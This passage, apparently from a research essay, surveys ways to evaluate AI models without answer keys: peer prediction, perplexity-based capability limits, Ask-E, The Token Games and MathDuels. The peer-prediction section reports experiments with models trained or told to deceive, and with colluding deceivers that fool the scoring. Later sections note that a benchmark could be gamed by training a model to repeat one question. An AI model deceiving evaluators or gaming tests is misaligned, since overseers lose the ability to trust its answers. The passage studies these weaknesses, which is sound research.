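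Those newer models are far better at mathematics and programming than the ones Nie and colleagues used. If skill at judging always rose with skill at answering, the newer models should have judged better. The labels are opinions, and 92 pairs is a small test, but the result is a reason not to assume that a strong solver can replace an expert where no one can point to a definite mistake.

### Other models' answers

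If nobody knows the right answer, the answers of several models may still contain evidence about it. The simplest way to use them is to take the most common answer as the key, as some self-play methods do. Voting fails when most of the models are wrong, and votes are hard to count when the answers are long written arguments.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a method from economics called peer prediction. It scores an answer by how much it helps someone predict what the others will answer. A separate and possibly much weaker model does the predicting. It first estimates how likely model B's answer is, then reads model A's answer and estimates again. Model A's score is

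ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

Suppose the predictor gives B's actual answer a 50% chance at first. If A's answer, with its reasoning, raises this to 80%, A scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or 0.47. If A's answer is too vague to change the estimate, A scores 0. If A's answer misleads the predictor and lowers the estimate to 20%, A scores −0.92. The method repeats this for every pair of models and averages the results.

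A doesn't have to agree with B to earn points, because a correct answer can help predict a wrong one. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who got it wrong is much less able to guess the correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues present two theorems about when models do best by answering honestly. One, a classical result, assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Under that assumption, no model can expect a higher reward from lying if the others answer honestly. A stable pattern in which every model lies can't give higher expected rewards than universal honesty, but it can give equal ones. For example, if every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the predictor accounted for the swap, the answers would predict one another just as well.

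The other theorem lets the models' beliefs differ within limits, and shows that lying can then gain at most a small amount if there are enough models and predictors. For a question with four possible answers and fairly mild limits on how much beliefs vary (a combined bound of 2, in the theorem's units), the theorem requires almost 1,500 answering models and as many predictors to hold the possible gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% probability. The experiments mostly used a handful of models and one predictor, so their results have to be judged without this guarantee.

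In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and scored them by peer prediction, using a predictor about 60 times smaller than Llama. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring did not use known correct answers. The same training with a judge model's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge was 50 times larger than the predictor.

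Small predictors were often better than large ones at exposing deception. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror and model A to a witness. The witness makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, but a weak juror depends on the witness, so an honest witness helps a great deal and a dishonest one does a lot of damage. The pattern isn't completely regular, and in one pairing the method preferred the honest answer only 44% of the time.

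The scores also depend on how many of the models are lying. With one deceiver among four models, the scores favoured the honest ones. With two or three, scores from a 7-billion-parameter predictor favoured the deceivers. A much smaller predictor was less affected, but no theorem covers models that collude. Collusion is a serious worry when the models are copies of one another or had similar training.

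According to the theorems, peer prediction rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so models with the same false belief will confirm one another's answers even if none of them is lying. The results by subject suggest where this might matter. The correlation between a model's average peer-prediction score and its actual accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics, roughly zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Across all subjects, a judge with 7 billion parameters was somewhat better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than peer prediction with any predictor. Peer prediction seems most useful when the models under test are much stronger than any available judge and most of them are honest.

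### Text itself

Text comes with its own answer key for next-token prediction, because the correct answer is the token that follows. A tester needs only text that the model hasn't seen.

The usual measure is perplexity, where lower is better. Log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

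OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to use log-perplexity as a common measure. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on company code kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't claim to know what they will be.

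He proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have taken up perplexity as a possible measure for such limits. Perplexity is attractive here because it measures prediction, so it remains usable after models surpass the people who write exams, and it can fall before anyone has thought of a test for a new model's abilities.

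Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

Comparing companies is harder, because each measures perplexity on its own code and divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, even though the models predicted the word equally well. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word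 than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Measuring perplexity per character would fix the tokenization problem. To fix the problem of different test text, the companies would need to share a text, and each would have to trust the others to keep it out of training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures and three objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it takes no account of the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the loss of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities:

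| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ greatly in ability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores well below o3. Ranking finished models by loss can therefore put them in the wrong order.

Kaplan also objects that a company could shift the number by changing its training mix or the format of the evaluation, without changing what the model can do. And a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger.

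Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress could continue under such a limit by comparing open-weight models that had the same perplexity before reinforcement learning. Their scores on a general index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the leading private models behave similarly, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, freezing perplexity would slow progress by about half at most.

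## Writing a question at a chosen difficulty

In Pratt and colleagues' Ask-E, the model under test writes mathematics questions for other models to answer. Its score depends on which of those models get its questions right, so nobody has to write an answer key. Other tests change where the answers come from, and so how researchers mark the model, but the model still only answers questions or makes predictions.

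### Why one solver is not enough

Writing a question that a model gets wrong takes no skill. In August, anyone who had heard of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur, could have asked for a proof and expected every model to fail.

Pratt and colleagues' example soon went out of date. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checkers had confirmed it by the next day. The argument doesn't depend on the problem staying open, because a person could ask for the proof without any idea of how to find it.

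It is just as easy to write a question that a model gets right, such as 1 + 1. Pratt and colleagues therefore use two solvers and ask for a "calibrated question", which exactly one of them gets right. Both solvers would get a trivial question right and an impossible one wrong. They are called boundary solvers because their abilities set the lower and upper limits of the target difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) notes that difficulty depends on who attempts a question and how many attempts they get. Ask-E keeps both constant by using two particular models and giving each one attempt.

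The rating formula gives an idea of how much aim matters. The chance of a calibrated result is the chance that the first solver is right and the second wrong, plus the chance of the reverse:

| Gap between the solvers, in units | Question halfway between them | Question four units easier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4% |
| 1 | 53% | 4% |
| 4 | 79% | 12% |

Even two solvers of similar ability will split on a question of the right difficulty about half the time, with one right and the other wrong, while solvers rarely split on a question that is much too easy. But two equally able solvers will also split half the time, purely by luck, if each has an even chance of answering correctly. A split in one session is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in ability.

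### A session from start to finish

The question writer is told its task but not which two models are the solvers. It has four probing rounds to find out what they can do. In each round it drafts a question and a solution in private, then sends only the question. The solvers answer without any memory of earlier rounds, and the writer sees their final answers with a short summary of how they reached them. Nobody tells the writer which answers are right, so it has to rely on its own solution.

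After the fourth round it writes a final question, and its part in the session is over. Both boundary solvers answer this question, and a third model, the cross-check solver, answers it three times. Unless those three answers agree, the session doesn't count as a success. This rule is meant to catch questions with no stable answer, such as asking the solvers to flip a coin, and it rejected at most 1% of any writer's sessions. If the three answers do agree, there are three possible outcomes:

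- The question is calibrated if exactly one boundary solver gives the same answer.
- It is too easy if both do.
- It is too hard if neither does.

A writer that fails to produce a readable final question also gets no credit.

Pratt and colleagues print one session in full. The writer is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the solvers are Ministral (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion).

| Round | Question | Ministral | Qwen3.5-27B |
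|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | The remainder when 2023^2023 is divided by 100 | 67 | 67 |
| Probe 2 | The tenth term of a sequence | 4181 | 4181 |
| Probe 3 | How many strings of 8 letters, using A, B and C, never contain "AB"? | 1393 | 2584 |
| Probe 4 | The expected number of rolls of a die to get two sixes in a row | 42 | 42 |
| Final | How many strings of 6 letters, using A, B, C and D, never contain "AB"? | 2397 | 2911 |

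Ministral's only mistakes are in the two questions about strings. There is a short way to solve them. Let S(n) be the number of allowed strings of length n. Adding any of the three letters to an allowed string of length n − 1 gives 3 × S(n − 1) strings. The only bad ones among them end in "AB", and each of those is an allowed string of length n − 2 followed by "AB". So

S(n) = 3 × S(n − 1) − S(n − 2)

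There is one empty string and three strings of length 1, so the counts are 1, 3, 8, 21, 55, 144, 377, 987, 2584. With four letters, the 3 in the formula becomes a 4, and the counts are 1, 4, 15, 56, 209, 780, 2911. The cross-check solver also answered 2911, so Qwen was right, Ministral was wrong and the question was calibrated.

The sequence in the second probe happens to follow the same rule as the three-letter strings. But that question gave a formula for the next term, so Ministral only had to calculate, and it did so correctly. It probably had trouble with the strings because it had to turn a description into a rule. Gemini reached a similar conclusion in its private notes and chose the final question to exploit this weakness.

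### How five models scored

The benchmark has 20 boundary solvers. Seventeen are open-weight models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three are Gemini Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line. Each question writer has ten sessions with each of the 190 possible pairs of solvers, or 1,900 sessions in total.

| Question writer | Reasoning setting | Calibrated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 44.9% |
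| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | low | 25.2% |

The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it replies. It differs between writers, so each score is for a particular configuration and may not be that model's best. The second and third models are effectively tied, at about four sessions apart. The two-point gap between the last two could also be due to chance, because the margin of error on that difference is nearly three points even if all the sessions are independent. Both Qwen models are also among the 20 solvers, so in a tenth of their sessions they write questions for a copy of themselves.

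Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one solver was small and the other large, which leaves a wide range of difficulty to aim at. It did less well with two small solvers and worst with two large ones, where the range is narrow and the questions also have to be hard. It tended to write questions that were too easy for two large solvers and too hard for two small ones. Among the five writers, those with lower scores tended to write a larger share of questions that were too easy.

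Pratt and colleagues worried that a writer might ignore the pair it was given and always write at one difficulty that falls inside many of the ranges. To check, they had a separate small model attempt the questions each writer produced for an easy pair and for a hard pair. The small model failed substantially more often on the stronger writers' questions for the hard pair than on their questions for the easy pair, so those writers were adjusting the difficulty to the pair. The weaker writers' two sets differed little or not at all.

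But a writer that didn't adjust could have scored higher than any of them. Suppose it asks the same question in every session, and ten of the 20 solvers always get it right while the other ten always get it wrong. The question is then calibrated for every pair with one solver from each group, which is 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 pairs, for a score of 52.6%. If seven solvers always got it right and the other 13 always got it wrong, the score would still be 47.9% (7 × 13 = 91 pairs).

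None of the five writers could easily have done this deliberately, because they knew nothing about the pool of solvers and carried nothing over from one session to the next. But a developer could find such a question in advance and train a model to ask it, because the list of solvers is public and the benchmark doesn't penalise repetition. This also makes 44.9% harder to interpret. It is less than half of a perfect score, but some pairs may hardly differ at all, so nobody knows how high a writer could score by adjusting to each pair.

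### Searching or judging

In the sample session, Gemini seems to have chosen its question more by searching than by judging what each solver could do. It tried four different kinds of problem, found one that Ministral got wrong, and asked for the same thing with another letter and shorter strings. The instructions for the final round would even have allowed it to reuse a probing question unchanged.

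To measure how much the probes matter, Pratt and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 50 questions without any probing and tried each one on all 190 pairs. Only 16.3% of the results were calibrated, compared with 44.9% with probing, and 81.7% were too easy. If 18 of the 20 solvers got a typical question right, it would separate 36 of the pairs, or 19%, which is close to the measured 16.3%. So Gemini's unaided questions were too easy for this pool, and a harder set might have done much better without any probing.

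A good part of the improvement from 16.3% to 44.9% might come from searching alone, with the writer trying four questions blindly and repeating whichever one worked. If a question has a 16.3% chance of separating a pair, at least one of four such questions will separate it 51% of the time (1 − 0.837⁴). The real figure must be lower, because the successes without probing were mostly in pairs that included one of the weakest solvers. A successful probe also won't always work a second time. Pratt and colleagues have released the sessions, so other researchers can count how often the final question repeats or varies a successful probe.

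This kind of search still takes some ability. Gemini needed the correct answer to the third probe, 2584, to identify which solver had failed, and it had to pick a change to the question that was likely to keep the difficulty the same. People who write benchmarks also search. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, for example, tested their questions on the leading models.

Models may not be good at judging difficulty without trying questions out. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models how hard exam questions were for students, and compared their estimates with real students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28. GPT-5 reached 0.34, less than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44, so being better at solving problems didn't reliably help. The models were also little better than chance at predicting which questions they would get wrong.

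*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test. A small language model trained on questions with known difficulty estimated difficulty better than any chatbot model they prompted. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the comparison, tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Wang and colleagues advise caution about having models write questions at a target difficulty.

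Both studies are about what people find hard, and a model might be better at judging what other models find hard. The test without probing can't show whether this is true, because Gemini had no information about the solvers it was writing for. A better test of judgment would be to tell the writer which two models will answer, perhaps with examples of their past work, and let it ask only one question.

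### Whether the right solver wins

A session counts as calibrated whichever of the two solvers gets the question right. Pratt and colleagues don't require the stronger solver to be the one that is right, because they want to avoid relying on an outside ranking. They also point out that a weaker model can sometimes solve a problem that a stronger one can't.

If most splits were luck, however, the weaker solver would be right about as often as the stronger one. On Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions, the weaker solver alone was right in 75 of 853 calibrated sessions (8.8%). When one solver had under 4 billion parameters and the other had over 8 billion, this happened in 9 of 288 (3.1%).

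These figures look slightly better than they should because Pratt and colleagues define the weaker solver as the one with fewer right answers across the pair's ten final questions. Questions that both solvers get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the comparison, so the "weaker" solver is always the one that won fewer of the calibrated sessions. If a pair has five calibrated sessions and each is a coin toss, the solver with fewer wins will win 31% of them on average, not 50%. If a pair has only one, the weaker solver's share is always zero. But pairs averaged about 4.5 calibrated sessions, and 8.8% is far enough below 31% that most of the splits probably reflect real differences between the solvers.

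### Mistakes in the cross-check

The scoring also assumes that the cross-check solver is right. If the solver had made the same mistake as Ministral in the sample session and answered 2397 all three times, Ministral would have counted as right and Qwen as wrong, and the session would still have been calibrated. Asking three times removes careless slips, but it doesn't help if the solver makes the same mistake every time.

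Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the cross-check solver for the whole benchmark and the best question writer. To check whether this affected the results, Pratt and colleagues rescored every session with Claude Opus 5, which comes from a different company than any of the writers or solvers. No writer's score changed by more than 0.6 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same, so mistakes specific to Gemini probably had little effect on the results.

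The cross-check can't rule out mistakes that Gemini and Claude share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. This happens more with models from the same company, as the three Flash solvers and the cross-check solver are. It also happens more with accurate models, so using better models won't necessarily fix the problem.

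Using models from different companies may not help much either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to measure how often two models accept the same false claim. With one type of classifier, the rate was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for those from different families. With another type, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families made no consistent difference.

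The danger is probably smaller in Ask-E than these figures suggest. Two models that misjudge a true-or-false claim necessarily give the same wrong answer, but a counting problem has thousands of possible wrong answers, and two models will rarely give the same one unless both fall for the same trap in the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also much stronger than most of the solvers, so it should seldom fail on questions within their range.

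Pratt and colleagues go further and argue that the cross-check answer doesn't have to be correct. They compare Ask-E to a teacher who never works out the answer to an exam question, and only checks that part of the class agrees on one answer while the rest give different ones. They say that writing a question that produces this pattern takes essentially the same skill as writing one and knowing its answer. That is plausible when the students who agree are right. If they agree because they were all misled in the same way, the question still divides the class, but the better students may be among those marked wrong.

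### Moving up to stronger solvers

The solvers are much weaker than today's best models. The newest Gemini among them, Gemini 3 Flash, dates from December 2025. Pratt and colleagues also set the solvers to reason only a little, or not at all, and limit them to 6,000 tokens for the final question. A solver that runs out of tokens usually gets no credit. Pratt and colleagues think this is fair because a model that keeps going without settling on an answer usually can't solve the problem. But a writer could exploit the limit by setting long, routine calculations that only concise solvers finish in time.

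So Ask-E hasn't yet shown that a model can write questions that separate the best models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's low scores on pairs of large solvers suggest that this will be harder. Pratt and colleagues intend the pool to change over time, and adding a stronger solver only requires editing a configuration file. The task then gets harder as models improve, instead of saturating like an ordinary benchmark. But scores from before and after such a change are comparable only if researchers rerun the older question writers on the new pool, which they can't do once a company has withdrawn a model.

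Finding a cross-check solver will also become harder. Pratt and colleagues say it needs to be only as capable as the boundary solvers and can be weaker than the question writer. Such a model is easy to find while the boundary solvers are small. But if one of them is the best model in the world, a weaker cross-check solver will fail some of the questions that only the best model can solve. A second copy of the best model will tend to repeat the first copy's mistakes, so the session may count as calibrated whenever the other boundary solver disagrees, even if that solver is right.

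## Contests in which models set problems for one another

Ask-E tests question writers on a fixed pool of solvers, so researchers have to update the pool as models improve. In a contest, each model writes problems for its rivals and solves theirs, so the problems can get harder when a stronger model joins. Henniger and Poesia (2026) run such a contest in *The Token Games*, as do Xu and colleagues in *MathDuels*. Both teams took the idea from the public duels of sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians.

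### A duel in Venice

In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior, a Venetian arithmetician, challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher. Each left 30 sealed problems with a notary, and they had 40 or 50 days to solve each other's. According to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, the stake was a lavish dinner for each unsolved problem. By custom, contestants could set only problems they could solve themselves.

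MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, a collection of quotations mostly from Tartaglia, includes some of Fior's problems. In one, a number and its cube root add up to 6. In another, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats and makes a profit equal to the cube root of what he paid. If y is the cube root, the two problems become

y³ + y = 6

y³ + y = 500

All 30 of Fior's problems reduced to cubic equations of this type. Katscher explains in *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation* that Fior had studied under Scipione dal Ferro, who had found a general solution but never published it. Tartaglia discovered the rule himself eight days before the deadline and then solved all 30 problems within two hours. His own problems were all of different kinds, and Fior solved none of them.

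The contest didn't need an examiner who knew more than the contestants. Anyone could check that 4.366 and its cube root, 1.634, add up to 6, even without knowing how to find them. There was also no upper limit on difficulty, because better mathematicians could have set each other harder problems. But Fior's 30 problems all tested the same skill, so one discovery was enough to solve them all. And a score of 30 to 0 showed who was better, but not by how much.

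### Duels with programming puzzles

In The Token Games, a problem is a short function in the programming language Python. The function takes a value and returns True or False, and the solver has to find a value that makes it return True. Here is a simple example:

```python
def mystery(x):
    return type(x) is int and x > 100 and x**2 % 1000 == 444
```

A puzzle can be, for example, a function that returns True for any whole number above 100 whose square ends in 444. One answer is 462, because 462² = 213,444. Another is 538, and a solver may give either. Running the function shows whether an answer is right, so the contest needs no answer key or judge. In one duel, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a puzzle with the intended answer 233,341,700,023, and GPT-5.5 found that 1 also worked.

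In each round, the writer shows its opponent the function and keeps a sample solution private. If that solution doesn't work, the opponent gets a point, under the old rule against setting problems one can't solve. Otherwise the opponent tries to solve the puzzle, and the writer gets a point if the opponent fails. A duel lasts 14 rounds, and each side writes seven puzzles. The writer sees the puzzles from earlier rounds and is told not to repeat them, while the opponent sees only the current one.

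Henniger and Poesia entered 16 models, two of them at two reasoning settings, for 18 entries in total. Each pair of entries met six times, which made 918 duels and 12,852 puzzles. The tournament cost $2,348 in model usage fees, or about $2.56 per duel. Humanity's Last Exam offered more than 200 times the tournament's total cost in prizes alone.

| What happened | Share of puzzles | Who scored |
|---|---|---|
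| The opponent solved the puzzle | 55.6% | Nobody |
| The writer's own solution was wrong | 28.2% | The opponent |
| The writer's solution worked, but the opponent failed | 16.3% | The writer |

The models that wrote the puzzles usually failed to score. Most often their puzzles were too easy for the opponent, but more than a quarter of the time the writers couldn't solve their own puzzles.

Solving a puzzle earns the solver no points and only stops the writer from earning one. As a result, about 63% of all points came from writers' mistakes. Five of the 18 entries made two thirds of those mistakes, so the weaker entries' scores depend heavily on whether they can get their own puzzles right.

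Some of the mistakes were only slips in arithmetic, since the writers evidently had to work out their solutions without running code. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for whole numbers u and v such that u² − 61v² = 1, with v above 10¹⁷. The smallest solution has u = 1,766,319,049. Squaring that, doubling the result and subtracting 1 gives the u of the next solution, whose v is large enough. Gemini's method was correct, but its value for the new u was wrong at the sixth digit, so it lost the point.

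### Which models write hard puzzles

The entries failed in quite different ways. In this table, a puzzle is sound if the writer's own solution works:

| Entry | Own solution wrong | Sound puzzles that beat the opponent | Opponents' sound puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.2% | 64.3% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7% | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.5% | 37.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning | 66.4% | 28.3% | 89.3% |
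| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.2% | 1.9% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 0.6% | 20.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote puzzles that it could solve, but almost every other model could solve them too. GPT-4o usually got its own puzzles wrong, and the ones it got right were too easy. The two GPT-5.5 entries were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The one that reasoned less was about seven times as likely to get its own puzzle wrong, but the two differed much less in how well they solved other models' puzzles. A model's result in the contest therefore depends a good deal on how long it works on its own puzzles before sending them.

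Three smaller models later attempted the sound puzzles outside the duels. Together they solved 96% of Claude Haiku 4.5's puzzles but only 23% of GPT-5.4's, so GPT-5.4's puzzles were hard for more than the opponents it happened to face. (Cryptographic tricks account for some of this difficulty, which raises a separate question about fairness.)

Puzzles also became harder during a duel. Opponents solved 83.5% of the sound puzzles in the first round and 75.0% in the sixth, and the rate then stayed between about 74% and 78%, so writers seem to adjust early and then stop. The share of puzzles for which the writer's own solution was wrong also rose, from 22.5% in the first round to between 27% and 30% in later rounds. Those puzzles probably include some of the most ambitious ones, so the solve rates may understate how much the writers tried to increase the difficulty.

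The results were fairly repeatable. Each pairing ran three times with the same model writing first, and 61% of pairings had the same result every time. In 18%, each model won at least once. If every duel were a coin toss between a win and a loss, those figures would be 25% and 75%. Results were most repeatable at the two ends of the ranking, so a model's exact place in the middle means little. The result was the same all three times in 88% of GPT-5.4's pairings, compared with 44% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

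Models also lost some points to formatting. Claude Opus 4.8 found Gemini's own answer to one puzzle but put quotation-like marks around it, so the function returned False. Such errors add little noise, but they matter more for models that fail only a handful of puzzles.

### Mathematics problems with a verifier

The problems in MathDuels are more like ordinary exam questions. Each of the 19 models writes 30 of them, five in each of six areas such as algebra and probability, for a total of 570. This spread prevents a model from relying on a single speciality the way Fior did.

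Writing a problem takes three stages. The first produces a prompt for a particular area of mathematics, the second produces a problem and an answer, and the third makes the problem harder. Xu and colleagues found that the error rate rose from 5.1% to 25.0% as they added stages. As in The Token Games, models make more mistakes about their own work when the goal is a harder problem.

Answers to these problems can't be checked by running a function, so Xu and colleagues compare the models' answers. There is no further check if all the models agree, but if they disagree, a verifier decides which answer is correct or excludes the problem as badly posed. The main verifier is GPT-5.4, which is also one of the contestants. Only 11 problems were dropped, leaving 559 valid ones in the final set.

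Checking answers only when solvers disagree saves work and harms the rankings less than one might expect. If every solver gives the same wrong answer, they all get credit, so none of them gains on the others. But the problem's writer loses out, because a problem that fooled every solver looks like an easy one.

When the answers disagree, it is often the writer who is wrong. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, asked how many subsets of the numbers from 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. One way to solve this is to imagine 12 chairs in a ring and count the ways to mark some of them with at least two unmarked chairs between any two marked ones:

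- No chairs: 1 way
- One chair: 12 ways
- Two chairs: 42 ways
- Three chairs: 40 ways
- Four chairs: 3 ways

The correct answer is 98. Kimi's own answer was 199, but 16 of the 19 models got 98, and the verification step corrected the key.

The Token Games would have taken a point from Kimi and discarded the puzzle. MathDuels keeps the problem because the question itself is sound. But this could reward a model for setting problems far beyond its own ability and guessing the answers, leaving the other contestants and the verifier to find the correct ones. Xu and colleagues therefore limit the credit a writer can earn for a hard problem if the writer's stated answer was wrong.

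They then fit the Rasch model to the right and wrong answers. A model's writing rating comes from the estimated difficulties of its problems, so the rating rises more for a problem that strong solvers fail to solve than for one that only weak solvers fail to solve.

The overall rating is the average of the solving and writing ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first with 1919 and GPT-5.4 second with 1870, but their margins of error overlap, and GPT-5.4 would lead narrowly if solving counted for three quarters of the total. Grok 4.20 is 12th but could plausibly be anywhere from 7th to 14th, so the middle of this ranking is about as uncertain as in The Token Games.

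Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the hardest problems in MathDuels, but GPT-5.4 does so in The Token Games, by a wide margin. The contests use different kinds of problems and different ways of prompting the writers, so a high writing score in one format may not carry over to another.

Even within mathematics, difficulty depends on the subject. Solvers averaged 82.5% in discrete mathematics, which covers subjects like counting and networks, and 92.2% in probability and statistics. Xu and colleagues suggest that models can write discrete problems that look simple but have a hidden structure, while their probability problems tend to follow familiar patterns. They don't take the gap to mean that discrete mathematics is harder in general. A contest can therefore make a subject look nearly solved because the contestants are bad at writing hard questions about it.

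### Whether a contest can saturate

Henniger and Poesia say that their contest avoids saturation by design, and Xu and colleagues argue that difficulty in theirs grows with the strength of the contestants. The best evidence for this comes from MathDuels, where, after new models joined, a solver previously in the top three failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of those written by the other models.

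With 30 problems from each new model, this amounts to about 16 failures. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the contest became harder for an older model without people writing new questions. But the result doesn't show that new models can write problems that separate the new models from one another, which a contest needs to avoid saturation.

In The Token Games, two models already solve nearly every sound puzzle they receive. GPT-5.4 failed five of 455, and GPT-5.5 failed 12 of 494. This difference could easily be chance. The comparison also favours GPT-5.4, because its own puzzles are the hardest in the tournament and it never has to solve them in a duel. When GPT-5.4 later tried those puzzles without the notes it had made while writing them, it solved 82.8%.

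MathDuels has a similar weakness, because the 39% of valid problems that every solver got right only help show which models write easy questions. Adding more problems of the same kind would only slowly make the ratings more precise.

The leading models still differ in how well they write puzzles. The opponent failed to solve 64.3% of GPT-5.4's sound puzzles and 42.3% of GPT-5.5's. So the contest as a whole hasn't saturated, but among the top models it now mostly tests puzzle writing. This makes it less useful for comparing how well they solve problems, because a model that writes better puzzles may not be better at solving them.

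If solvers improved until they could answer every sound puzzle, only writers' mistakes would earn points. A model could then avoid losing points by setting trivial puzzles and solving whatever it received. Two such models would draw every duel 0–0, and the ranking would mostly measure carefulness. The rules allow harder puzzles, so avoiding this outcome depends on whether writers can keep finding fair ones that are hard for models as strong as themselves.

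**Rating a model far stronger than the rest.** A model that wins nearly every duel is clearly the best, but the size of its lead is hard to measure. On the Elo scale, winning 99% of duels against an opponent corresponds to a lead of about 800 points, and winning 99.9% to about 1,200. Each entry plays only 102 duels in the tournament, so one more or one fewer loss would change its rating greatly. If the model wins them all, the raw formula puts no upper limit on its rating. GPT-5.4's rating already has a wide margin of error for this reason.

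Counting individual puzzles instead of whole duels gives more information, because a duel won by one point then counts for less than one won by seven. But this too stops working once the leader solves all its opponents' puzzles and they solve none of the leader's. Like Tartaglia's victory over Fior, the result would show that the leader is better, but not by how much. The contest needs another model of similar strength, which may not exist when a company has just released the best one, and adding more weak opponents wouldn't help much.

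**When the verifier is a contestant.** GPT-5.4 is the best solver in MathDuels and also judges which answers are right when contestants disagree. Suppose it gets a problem wrong and the other 18 models get it right. If it repeats its mistake as judge, it gains credit and the others lose credit, which can affect the whole ranking.

To test for this, Xu and colleagues repeated the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two verifiers agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. When both kept a problem, their answers matched 99.4% of the time, differing on only two problems. Each verifier was wrong about one of the two. Xu and colleagues corrected both errors by taking each verifier's most common verdict from three attempts.

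The second figure is good evidence that the choice of verifier hardly affected which answers counted as right. The first is weak evidence of how well either model recognises a badly posed problem. Only 11 of the 570 problems dropped out, so a verifier that never excluded anything would have agreed with the final decisions about 98% of the time. Gemini is also a contestant, and comparing the two models can't reveal mistakes they share.

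A contest can reduce the influence of any single contestant by having them all judge. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), every model ranks the anonymous answers of all the models, including its own. This dilutes each model's preference for its own answers, but it also lets weak models help judge strong ones, and a majority can still outvote the only model with the right answer.

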